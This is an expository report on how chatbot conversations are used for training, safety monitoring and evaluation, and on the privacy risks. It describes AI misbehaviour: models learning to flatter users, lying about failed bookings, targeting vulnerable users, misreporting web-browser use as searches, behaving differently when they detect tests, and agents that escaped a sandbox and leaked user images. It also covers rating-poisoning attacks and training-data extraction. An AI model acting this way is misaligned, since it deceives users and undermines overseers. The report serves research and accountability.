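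These are allegations, and the April episode supports the one about effects better than the one about intent, because training on approval can produce flattery that nobody planned. But OpenAI chose to release the update despite its testers' doubts, and a court could judge that decision separately from the training.

### How people respond to flattery

The strongest evidence that people reward flattery, and may be worse off for it, comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. When given prompts describing harmful or dishonest acts,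 such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

In one case, someone asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. The Decoder reported that GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". Newer models have replaced many of those in the study, so its percentages do not describe today's chatbots.

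Cheng's team then randomly assigned 2,405 people in the United States to get either flattering or critical replies in three experiments. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts, where willingness to make amends fell by 28% and 21%. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

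Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they were also 13% more willing to return to the flattering chatbot with similar questions. They rated both kinds of reply as about equally objective, according to Fortune (2026), so many may not have noticed the flattery. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but the reply influenced them just as much. Making it sound more neutral and machine-like didn't reduce its influence either.

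The experiments measured what people intended or wrote soon after reading a reply, but not whether they later made up with the other person. In the live conversations, the researchers had no independent verdict on who was in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to feel more certain. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because Reddit users had already judged them.

Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral comparison, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from participants disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. The distinction hardly matters for a company that trains on ratings, because the flattering reply scores higher either way.

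### Manipulation in simulated conversations

Williams and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on approval could teach a model worse behavior than flattery. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

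Some simulated users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, some asked the chatbot to book a ticket, some were unsure whether to try something risky, and others asked about politics. Within a few rounds, the chatbot had learned to encourage violence and drug use, leave out the dangers of risky choices and agree with extreme political views. When the booking system failed, the chatbot often told the user that the booking had succeeded. The user could not see the error and gave the chatbot a good rating.

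Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did. Even when only 2% did, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else proper advice. Giving everyone proper advice would please 98% of users, but a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can please them all, so training still rewards targeting the minority, however small it is.

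The chatbot could tell the vulnerable users from the others because each simulated user came with background information. For the vulnerable users, this information implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, although the result also held when the description did not reveal this directly. A commercial chatbot might find similar clues in a user's earlier messages or in its memory of past conversations.

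This kind of manipulation is hard to detect. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which did not contain the clues that set off the harmful behaviour. The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either, since it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The team tried two remedies, one of which was to add conventional safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was under control.

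The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations with harmful replies before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was best in every scenario. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was much worse at recognizing this as harmful.

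These experiments show what can happen but don't measure how often it happens in commercial products. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble and acknowledged that the one about risky choices was unrealistic. They also trained mainly on approval, without anything like the primary reward signal that OpenAI says had restrained GPT-4o. However, the problem extended beyond one small model to Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

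The GPT-4o update and the premature goodbyes of Han and colleagues' chatbot at Meta have since confirmed the milder part of the finding with real users. Neither case shows whether a model treated vulnerable users differently, which would require a separate test.

### Deliberately misleading ratings

Some people may also use ratings to change a model on purpose. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user could change a model's behaviour for everyone just by writing requests and rating replies, once the developer trained on that feedback. A few hundred interactions were enough to make models repeat invented facts or fake financial news, or write insecure code. The models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests could miss the damage.

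The experimental conditions favoured the attacker. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them directly on the ratings. In the main experiments, 10% of the 2,000 training examples were malicious. One person's ratings would be a far smaller share of the data at a large provider, which might also filter them. Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of malicious examples can matter more than their share. If this also applies to ratings, a huge dataset would offer less protection than it seems.

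A company can limit how much any one account's ratings count, and it can look for groups of accounts that rate in unusual ways. Both defences require it to keep ratings linked to accounts for a while, which somewhat reduces users' privacy.

### Remedies

GPT-4o flattered users even though ratings were only one of several signals in its training, a safeguard developers often cite. As the wedding example shows, the other signals have to be strong on the questions where approval misleads. A developer could also vary the weight of ratings by subject, counting them for an email's tone but ignoring them for advice about health or quarrels.

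Asking later might give better answers, because a month after the wedding the man may know whether the chatbot's advice helped. OpenAI promised to pay more attention to long-term satisfaction, and Cheng and colleagues also urge developers to look beyond immediate reactions. But a long-term measure, such as whether someone comes back next month, could still reward flattery, which made people more willing to return. Asking the man directly also has limits, because if he never apologized, he won't find out how his sister would have responded. Delayed questions also require the company to keep the conversation, and its link to the user, for longer.

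Trained reviewers have no stake in a user's quarrel and can follow a written standard. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually knows nothing about the reviewer who will judge its answer, so it cannot tailor its manipulation to the reviewer as it can to a user. But reviewers can still make mistakes, and models can learn to exploit them. Williams and colleagues describe a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human judgements learned to mislead people about whether factual and coding answers were correct. Review also requires someone to read the conversations, as contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies for sycophancy already do.

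Testing models before release is the most direct remedy for ordinary flattery. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require audits using measures like theirs. A developer could also describe the same quarrel from each side and check whether the chatbot tells both people that they are right. Such tests would probably have caught the April update, because its flattery was widespread, but they could easily miss a model that manipulates only a small minority of users. To catch such a model, testers would need conversations that resemble the training data and contain signs of vulnerability. The company must also be willing to delay a model that fails the tests, even if users love it.

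### Whether conversations or approval are to blame

The main problem is treating approval as the goal. A company that never used customers' conversations could hire people to rate answers and still produce a flattering chatbot, if those people preferred flattery as Cheng's participants did. Another company could take the man's question about the wedding from a real conversation, ignore his rating and have reviewers judge the replies for honesty. He would lose just as much privacy, since his words would be in the training data, but his liking for praise would not affect the result.

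Training on users' ratings adds two dangers that using paid reviewers largely avoids. A conversation can reveal what a particular user will reward, which makes targeted manipulation possible, and anyone with an account can submit misleading ratings. Both are good reasons to be more careful with users' ratings than with their requests. Opting out offers little protection against either danger, because people who opt out still use the same model.

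Developers might lose little by giving up approval as a goal, since Jin and colleagues' models gained more from real requests than from users' reactions to the answers. Complaints can still be useful without serving as a reward. If a user writes "you told me the booking went through", a developer can check the booking system's records before deciding what the chatbot should learn from the complaint.

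## Using real conversations to find model failures

A company can learn from conversations without training a model on them. It can search them for the model's mistakes, count how often each kind occurs and check whether a new model still makes them. It may then fix the mistakes using something other than the conversations, such as a new rule or example answers from experts.

### How Clio groups conversations

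Anthropic built Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) to study how people use Claude without having employees read their chats. A model first summarises each conversation by answering a question about it, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out names and other identifying details. Dana's request for help with her letter might become "The user asked for help writing to a landlord about mould". Clio converts these summaries into embeddings and groups those with similar meanings. To describe a group, a model compares 50 summaries from inside it with 50 similar ones from outside, then writes a title and two sentences. Clio also sorts the groups into broader categories, so an analyst can start with a few dozen subjects and work down to thousands of narrower ones.

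To protect privacy, Clio also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how such summaries can leak information, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. Dana's letter could therefore appear only as part of a larger group, perhaps one about housing repairs.

Tamkin's team tested these protections on 5,000 conversations. An automated check found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. These results are good but don't guarantee privacy. Later systems try to guarantee it with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. In accuracy tests, Clio put 94% of 19,476 invented conversations into the right category, but only 84% of a second set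 about harmful subjects.

Anthropic used Clio to describe what people did in a million Claude conversations from October 2024, but the findings about its safeguards matter more for alignment. Its safety classifiers flagged harmless conversations, including requests for help with CVs and questions about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and often missed translations of sexual content. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would have had no reason to act.

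For safety investigations like this one, Anthropic switches off Clio's minimum group size and final privacy check, and a small number of authorized employees can trace the results to individual accounts. Clio is therefore less private when used to catch abuse than when used to produce statistics. In either case, it is not much use for finding a single extreme case, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

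### Conversations that may leave users worse off

Anthropic later used Clio to look for harm to users themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for three ways a chatbot might disempower someone: distorting their beliefs about reality, making moral judgements for them, or taking over their personal decisions. In severe cases of the first kind, Claude told users that relatives or intelligence services really were conspiring against them. In cases of the third kind, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged.

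A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each problem from "none" to "severe". It found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe risks were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

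Sharma's team also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have taken actions that didn't reflect their own values. Some users in the second group had sent a message the chatbot drafted and immediately regretted it. These figures probably miss many cases, since people rarely return to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong.

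The severity ratings are less certain than the size of the sample suggests. In a check of 50 conversations, the model's ratings matched a person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. A check this small can't rule out one false alarm in every 2,000 conversations, which would account for most of the 0.076%. The first screening caused errors in the other direction by dropping about 12% of the conversations in which the full ratings would have found a moderate or severe risk.

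The study also used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs up more often than average, for all three kinds of risk. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell well below average only when users had acted on the chatbot's judgements or scripts, which they often regretted.

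This result from ordinary use fits the experiments in which people preferred flattering replies. It doesn't show that users would have disliked a better answer, because each rating covered a whole conversation and users had no alternative to compare it with. But a company that looked only at ratings would have counted these conversations as successes. Sharma's team found the problem by judging the text against written definitions of harm.

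They then checked whether a conventional reward model would discourage disempowering answers. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts and picked the answer the reward model scored highest. This neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of disempowering answers, so developers who want less of this behaviour probably have to penalize it specifically.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

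OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. The table's last column applies OpenAI's percentages to 800 million weekly users, roughly the number Sharma and colleagues cite for ChatGPT at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
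| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit signs | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and the figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. OpenAI also warns that small changes in measurement can greatly affect the estimates. For example, suppose 100 of every million messages show signs of psychosis, and a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of the flagged messages would show signs of psychosis.

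OpenAI used data from real conversations, along with tests and user research, to learn where its models were failing. More than 170 clinicians then wrote ideal answers or rated the models' replies. OpenAI estimated that, after further training, replies that fell short of its standards were 65% less common in conversations about severe mental health symptoms and self-harm, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. It didn't say how common these replies had been in live use before the training, so outsiders can't tell how many remained.

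The new model also met OpenAI's standards in 92% of a set of difficult mental-health conversations, up from 27%. OpenAI built such tests around cases that its models were handling badly, so neither percentage describes ordinary use. The standards are also open to dispute, because the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Testing a new model on past conversations

In these studies, researchers found failures after users had encountered them. OpenAI uses production evaluations, which it first described in December 2025, to look for failures before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the method more fully. As in the example of Dana's letter, the unreleased model writes a new reply to a user's message from a past conversation. Another model checks the reply for 20 known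 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool, and a separate audit looks for new kinds. After release, the team measures the same behaviour in live conversations to check its forecast.

Tests built from real prompts are much harder for a model to recognize. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into ordinary use and tests. It labelled 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of conventional tests, often because of clues such as exam-style questions. In one group of conventional tests, which looked for scheming, the model's written reasoning showed that it knew it was being tested in 27% of cases. The rate in live use was 0.018%. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass conventional tests and still mistreat users.

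Past conversations can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. OpenAI discovered this "calculator hacking" only after release, but the team later detected it by applying its method to older conversations. Finding one fairly common failure in retrospect is encouraging, though it doesn't show that the method would find a rarer or better-hidden one.

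The forecasts had mixed success. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 using a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming nothing would change. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the test system and the live product, which better engineering could reduce.

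People who volunteer their conversations can supply some of the same evidence. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the method with WildChat, whose users had explicitly agreed to the release of their chats. In the main study, WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were much worse for failures linked to tools and longer tasks, which are scarce in its mostly short chats from 2023 and 2024. A newer public collection might narrow the gap, and it would let outsiders test models from several companies.

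### Whether refusing training keeps a conversation out

OpenAI's production evaluations excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations from users who had opted out of training. A separate coding experiment used sessions from the company's employees.

Clio's published results left out business customers and organizations with zero-retention agreements, but Tamkin and colleagues did not limit the sample to users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their chats. Most people in the sample had probably never given that permission, because Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default at the time. The company relied instead on its privacy policy, which allowed it to analyse aggregated and anonymized conversations.

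The disempowerment study probably included users who had opted out of having their conversations used for training. Sharma and colleagues describe a random sample of consumer conversations and don't mention excluding those users. The rated conversations are different, because rating a conversation allows Anthropic to keep and use it whatever the user's training setting.

OpenAI's mental-health estimates are the least clear about whether they include people who had opted out of training. The phrase "users active in a given week" suggests that they cover everyone, but OpenAI doesn't specify.

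### How many conversations a rare failure requires

Suppose a chatbot encourages a dangerous delusion in one of every 100,000 conversations. A company would need to sample about a million conversations at random to expect ten cases to study, and the actual number would usually be between 5 and 17. It would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. These figures assume that the cases are independent, and the results would be less certain if a few users returned to the same delusion every day.

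Opt-outs make a failure harder to find if the users affected by it opt out more often than others. In the next table, users withhold 10% of ordinary conversations and a varying share of those in which the failure occurs. The company then samples a million of the remaining conversations.

| Affected conversations withheld | Cases expected in a million | Sample needed to expect ten | Chance of finding none in a million |
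|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 million | Below 0.01% |
| 40% | 6.7 | 1.5 million | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3.3 | 3 million | 4% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 9 million | 33% |

A larger sample makes up for the lost cases but does not remove the selection bias. If users withhold 70% of the affected conversations, the failure will seem about a third as common as it is. The missing cases may also be the worst ones.

Williams and colleagues note that even a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. They suggest choosing conversations in which failure is more likely and then correcting the estimate for that selection. That would reduce the number of replies a new model has to write, but the company would still need a large pool of conversations to choose from.

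### Monitoring without long storage or training

There is a strong case for giving safety researchers broad access to user conversations. Rare failures don't show up in small samples, and coordinated abuse is visible only across accounts. People who opt out of having their conversations used for training are exposed to the same failures as everyone else. A company also can't ask permission for only the important conversations, because it doesn't know in advance which ones they are.

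Researchers didn't have to train a chatbot on these conversations to find the failures, and most of the research didn't need old conversations. Clio's survey of general use and the main disempowerment sample each covered about a week. The OpenAI team suspects that its forecasts would have been better if it had used only the most recent conversations. Anthropic could have done both of its studies if it had stored conversations for only 30 days, as it does for users who refuse training, instead of the five years that applies to users who allow it.

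The best argument for longer storage comes from Sharma's study of trends, which found that risky conversations became more common among those that users had rated, particularly from about June 2025. The researchers used rated conversations because Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary ones long enough, and they couldn't tell whether Claude had changed or different people had begun to give ratings. A random sample of all conversations from each month would have ruled out a change in who gave ratings as the explanation.

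Even so, a company can follow a trend without keeping everyone's conversations, by classifying them as they arrive and saving only the monthly totals. Researchers can't use totals to answer questions they think of later, but they often could use a modest sample from users who agree to longer storage. If 5% of conversations show a problem, a sample of 10,000 a month is enough to measure that share to within about 0.4 percentage points, apart from any bias in who agrees. Abuse investigations require longer storage only for the accounts involved.

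Correcting a failure may require training, as it did in OpenAI's work on mental health. The training examples can still come from clinicians or from invented conversations that reproduce the problem. Real conversations might work better, which is a reason to ask users for permission to train on them. The need for monitoring doesn't justify assuming that permission. Companies should also state next to the training setting whether safety research continues after a user opts out, because that user could reasonably think it stops.

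## How private information in conversations can be exposed

Once a company stores a conversation for training or safety research, people the user did not expect may see it. Contractors may read it, the company's systems may leak it, a model trained on it may reproduce parts of it, and a court may order the company to hand it over. How much this harms the user depends largely on what they typed.

### What people disclose

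*Trust No Bot* (2024), an early study by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, analysed real users' conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. It found identifying details in tasks where few people would expect them, such as translation and code editing. Someone who wants an email translated will often paste in all of it, including the sender's name and phone number. The study also found that software that looks for names and numbers misses much of the sensitive information. A detailed account of someone's drug use or sexual preferences may contain no identifying details.

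Researchers can also study disclosure through the memory features in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella found that about 65% of the ChatGPT memories he classified held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the person works. The other 35% were more sensitive, though not necessarily serious secrets. The categories he looked for included addiction, immigration status, domestic violence and financial distress.

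Garimella also combined each person's memories to estimate how easily someone could identify them, because facts that are harmless separately can reveal who a person is when combined. Suppose a user lives in a town of 50,000 people, and their memories contain three unrelated facts that are true of one resident in 10, one in 50 and one in 100. Since 50,000 / (10 × 50 × 100) = 1, only about one resident fits all three, and deleting the user's name would do little to protect them from a neighbour.

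### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations under the codename Project Lily, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 14 September 2026). The article is based on leaked internal documents and real prompts. The contractors rate and criticize the chatbot's replies, and they may see whole conversations.

The review is partly for alignment. The documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. This is a sensible use of reviewers after the failed GPT-4o update. But they can't judge whether a reply flatters someone without reading what that person wrote, and people often share the most personal information in the conversations where flattery does the most harm.

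The contractors do not see usernames, but according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. It sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. Such a summary can be revealing. The programmer Simon Willison, for example, had to repeat an experiment because ChatGPT had his location, the small California town of Half Moon Bay, from earlier chats. A reviewer may need this context to judge a personalized reply, but it also links the conversation to the rest of the person's history.

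OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information from prompts before reviewers see them, but acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through. It uses a model called Privacy Filter, which, according to its documentation, can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when context is limited.

Even a filter's low error rate matters when a conversation contains several identifying details. If a letter has five such details and the filter has a 95% chance of catching each one, it will catch all five only 77% of the time (0.95⁵), assuming the errors are independent. At 99%, about one letter in 20 would still reach the reviewer with an identifying detail in it.

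Cox's publication, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer at first, but pointed to a help page after the report appeared. A class action over the project followed. OpenAI's help pages list improving its models among the reasons for access, so the practice was not entirely secret. But someone who works with the prompts told Cox they didn't think users knew about it.

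Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. It says it does this only for users who switch the training setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. But the switch in Anthropic's 2025 pop-up window was already on, so users didn't have to turn it on themselves.

Most conversations probably never reach a reviewer. If 500 contractors each read 50 conversations a day for 250 days a year, they would read 6.25 million conversations. ChatGPT was receiving more than 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025. If a conversation averages ten messages, the contractors would read about one conversation in 15,000, and someone who has 1,000 conversations a year would have about a 7% chance that a contractor reads at least one. The workload is invented, and a company may not choose conversations at random, so the risk could be much higher for people who discuss the subjects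 a project is studying.

### Contractors who see photographs in Copilot

Two weeks later, *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) reported that at least hundreds of contractors review requests to Microsoft's Copilot, including photographs that users upload for editing. According to TechSpot's *Report finds that Microsoft Copilot's human reviewers can see users' uploaded photos* (2026), a contractor usually receives the request, the original photograph and two edited versions. The contractor chooses the better edit by checking whether Copilot made the requested change, left the rest of the image alone and avoided visible defects, and by judging the image's overall quality. Contractors are instructed to go with their first impression when in doubt. Comparisons of this kind can be used to train a reward model.

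Photographs are harder to de-identify than text, and one contractor said that faces are "always uncensored". The person in a photograph may also not be the person who uploaded it. If a colleague uploads a woman's picture, for example, she has no setting to keep it out of training.

Many of the requests were sexual. Contractors described requests to shorten a real woman's skirt or put people into sexual positions, as well as upskirt photographs and material promoting anorexia. Their job was to judge how well Copilot had carried out the requests, not to report them or decide whether Copilot should have accepted them. If Microsoft trains on such ratings without a strong separate safety signal, it will reward Copilot for complying. In these cases, human review could expose people's photographs and also make the model behave worse.

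Microsoft told 404 Media that it uses customer data as its terms describe, including for improvement. In May 2025, its policies excluded the contents of uploaded files from training. It is unclear whether Microsoft has changed that rule, treats photographs submitted for editing differently, or regards the ratings as testing rather than training.

### The 53 images

Stored training data can also leak when no reviewer is involved. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. According to Mills, this was the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

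The agents apparently found the images in OpenAI's training data, where the company kept them anonymized (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*). OpenAI had removed the account details, then used a version of its Privacy Filter to remove names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI says it cannot link the images back to accounts (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*). That gives users some protection, although removing account details doesn't change what a picture shows. Being unable to link the images to accounts presumably also prevents OpenAI from telling the affected users about the leak.

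The agents posted the images at unlisted links, which strangers were less likely to find. OpenAI called this "not an appropriate use of this data" and persuaded the hosting companies to remove most of the images. As of 28 September, it was still trying to get the rest removed.

OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated, or when its agents had posted them. It also didn't name the sites. Oreskovic could not determine whether the leak was part of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says only that the leaks happened before it added new safeguards in response to that incident.

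The number may also rise. OpenAI expected its review of the agents' logs to take months, and its teams were still finding new incidents of other kinds, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anonymized data may still contain identifying information and could leak while a model is working. Companies have long had to protect stored data from outside attackers and careless employees. An agent that can read training data and use the internet is a newer danger, because it can send the data out while working on an unrelated task.

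### How researchers measure memorization

A model can also expose training text that it has memorized, even if nobody has access to the stored data. In the usual test, researchers give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues it word for word, typically for 50 tokens. They need a long match because a model may produce a short, common phrase such as "I look forward to hearing from you" without having memorized that passage.

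The probability that a model reproduces a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

A small increase in a model's certainty about each token can make it much more likely to reproduce a whole passage. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 90%, the model will reproduce the passage about 0.5% of the time, but at 99% per token it will do so about 61% of the time. Even at 0.5%, a thousand attempts would have a 99% chance of producing the passage at least once, though someone looking for a secret would still have to recognize it among the other answers.

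Another test uses an invented secret called a canary. Researchers put it into the training data and then compare the probability the trained model gives it with the probabilities of similar secrets that were not there. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed a measure in 2019:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the canary).

Suppose the canary is a six-digit door code, which has a million possible values. If the model has learned nothing about it, the code will rank near the middle, giving it an exposure of about 1. If the code ranks first, its exposure is about 20. This test can detect partial memorization even in a model that would rarely print the code unprompted.

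Repetition increases memorization because training on each copy can raise the same probabilities again. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues estimated in 2022 that models generate a passage about 1,000 times as often if it appears ten times in the training data instead of once. Carlini's team found that larger models also reproduced more of their training text than smaller ones in the same family, since they have more capacity to store details that help predict only a few passages.

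A single letter like Dana's would therefore be at much less risk than a widely copied web page. But she might paste the same address into 50 letters, and developers may train on the same post-training dataset several times. Removing near-duplicate conversations, as Meta did for its AI characters, helps only if the conversations as a whole are similar, so it might not remove an address that recurs in a complaint, a job application and a recipe order.

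### What extraction studies have recovered

In the best-known extraction of training data from a commercial chatbot, Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages from a version of ChatGPT in 2023 for about $200. Some contained real people's contact details. The chatbot had appeared to reproduce little of its training data in ordinary tests, so its post-training had hidden memorized text without removing it.

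OpenAI has long since replaced that model, and the result concerned pretraining data. Nasr's team matched the passages with text on the public internet to confirm that the model had memorized them. Private conversations would not have appeared there, so the method could not have shown whether the model had memorized any.

Newer evidence indicates that models also reproduce data from post-training, the stage where user conversations are most useful. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) recovered significant amounts of this data from open models, including examples used to teach safety, mathematics and instruction following. A base model trained on the recovered data achieved a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

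The models also reproduced data from reinforcement learning. This is more surprising, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers it writes itself, which should make it less likely to memorize the wording of the training examples.

Barbero and colleagues argue that matching identical strings is a poor way to measure this, and compare embeddings instead, which can match passages even when the wording differs. This suits a developer who worries about competitors copying a dataset, since a reworded mathematics problem is just as useful for training. Embedding similarity is less conclusive evidence of a privacy leak. A model's text about a tenant with a mouldy bedroom may be close in meaning to Dana's letter even if the model has learned nothing about her. But a reworded sentence that keeps her address would expose her as much as an exact copy.

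No published study appears to have recovered an ordinary user's private conversation from the parameters of a deployed commercial chatbot. This is only moderately reassuring, because outsiders can't compare a model's answers with private training data, and users who see someone else's details may assume the model made them up. A provider could check far more easily, for example by adding fake conversations that contain canaries (unique made-up strings) to the training data and measuring how strongly the model memorized them.

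The closest known case is Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot that the company Scatter Lab built from users' private messages with other people. The chatbot revealed real names and addresses before the company withdrew it in January 2021. But it picked its replies from a database of stored messages, so it had not memorized them in the sense that extraction studies measure.

### The New York Times's demand for ChatGPT conversations

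Courts can require companies to disclose conversations whether or not a model has trained on them. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted ChatGPT logs as evidence, partly to see whether people used the chatbot to get around the newspaper's paywall.

The lawsuit first affected users' ability to delete their chats. In May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users chose to delete. The requirement to keep new chats ended that September.

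The New York Times asked OpenAI for 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). The demand later fell to 20 million, which OpenAI selected at random from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024. Business, education and API customers were not affected. OpenAI mentioned no exception for people who had opted out of training.

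OpenAI objected that most of these people had no connection with the case. It offered to search the sample for conversations that might include text from Times articles and hand over only those, along with statistics on how people had used ChatGPT. The Times refused, and its lawyers pointed out that another AI company had agreed to hand over 5 million chats in a different case.

A reasonable argument for the full sample was that even conversations containing no Times articles can matter to OpenAI's fair use defence, because they show what people generally use the chatbot for. Also, if OpenAI alone had chosen the relevant conversations, the Times would have had to trust its opponent's search.

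Wang sided with the Times and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The judges thought that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting who may see the material gave users enough protection. OpenAI had said that the newspaper's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would get access, and that the Times could not make the data public outside the court process.

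These limits make the disclosure very different from publication, but the sample is so large that even good de-identification would leave some people identifiable. When Anthropic tested Clio, an automated check found private information in about 10% of raw conversations. If the rate were the same in the ChatGPT sample, 2 million conversations would contain private information, and a procedure that fully cleaned 99% of them would still leave 20,000 with some private information in them.

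### Why deletion does not undo training

Deleting a conversation removes the stored text, if the company has no separate copy, but it doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. The company can't simply subtract the conversation's effect on the parameters, because every later training step started from parameters that the conversation had already changed.

Undoing the training step that used a conversation doesn't fully remove the conversation's effect, because that step also changed the ones after it. Suppose a model has a single parameter that starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards that example's target. The first example is a conversation from a user named Dana, with a target of 4, and the second is another user's conversation, with a target of 10. Training on Dana's conversation moves the parameter from 0 to 2, and training on the other moves it from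 2 to 6. If Dana then deletes her conversation, the company might subtract the 2 points that her conversation added, which leaves 4. But a model that had never seen her conversation would have moved from 0 to 5. The subtraction gives a different result because the second step was smaller than it would have been without the first. A real model has billions of parameters and goes through many thousands of steps.

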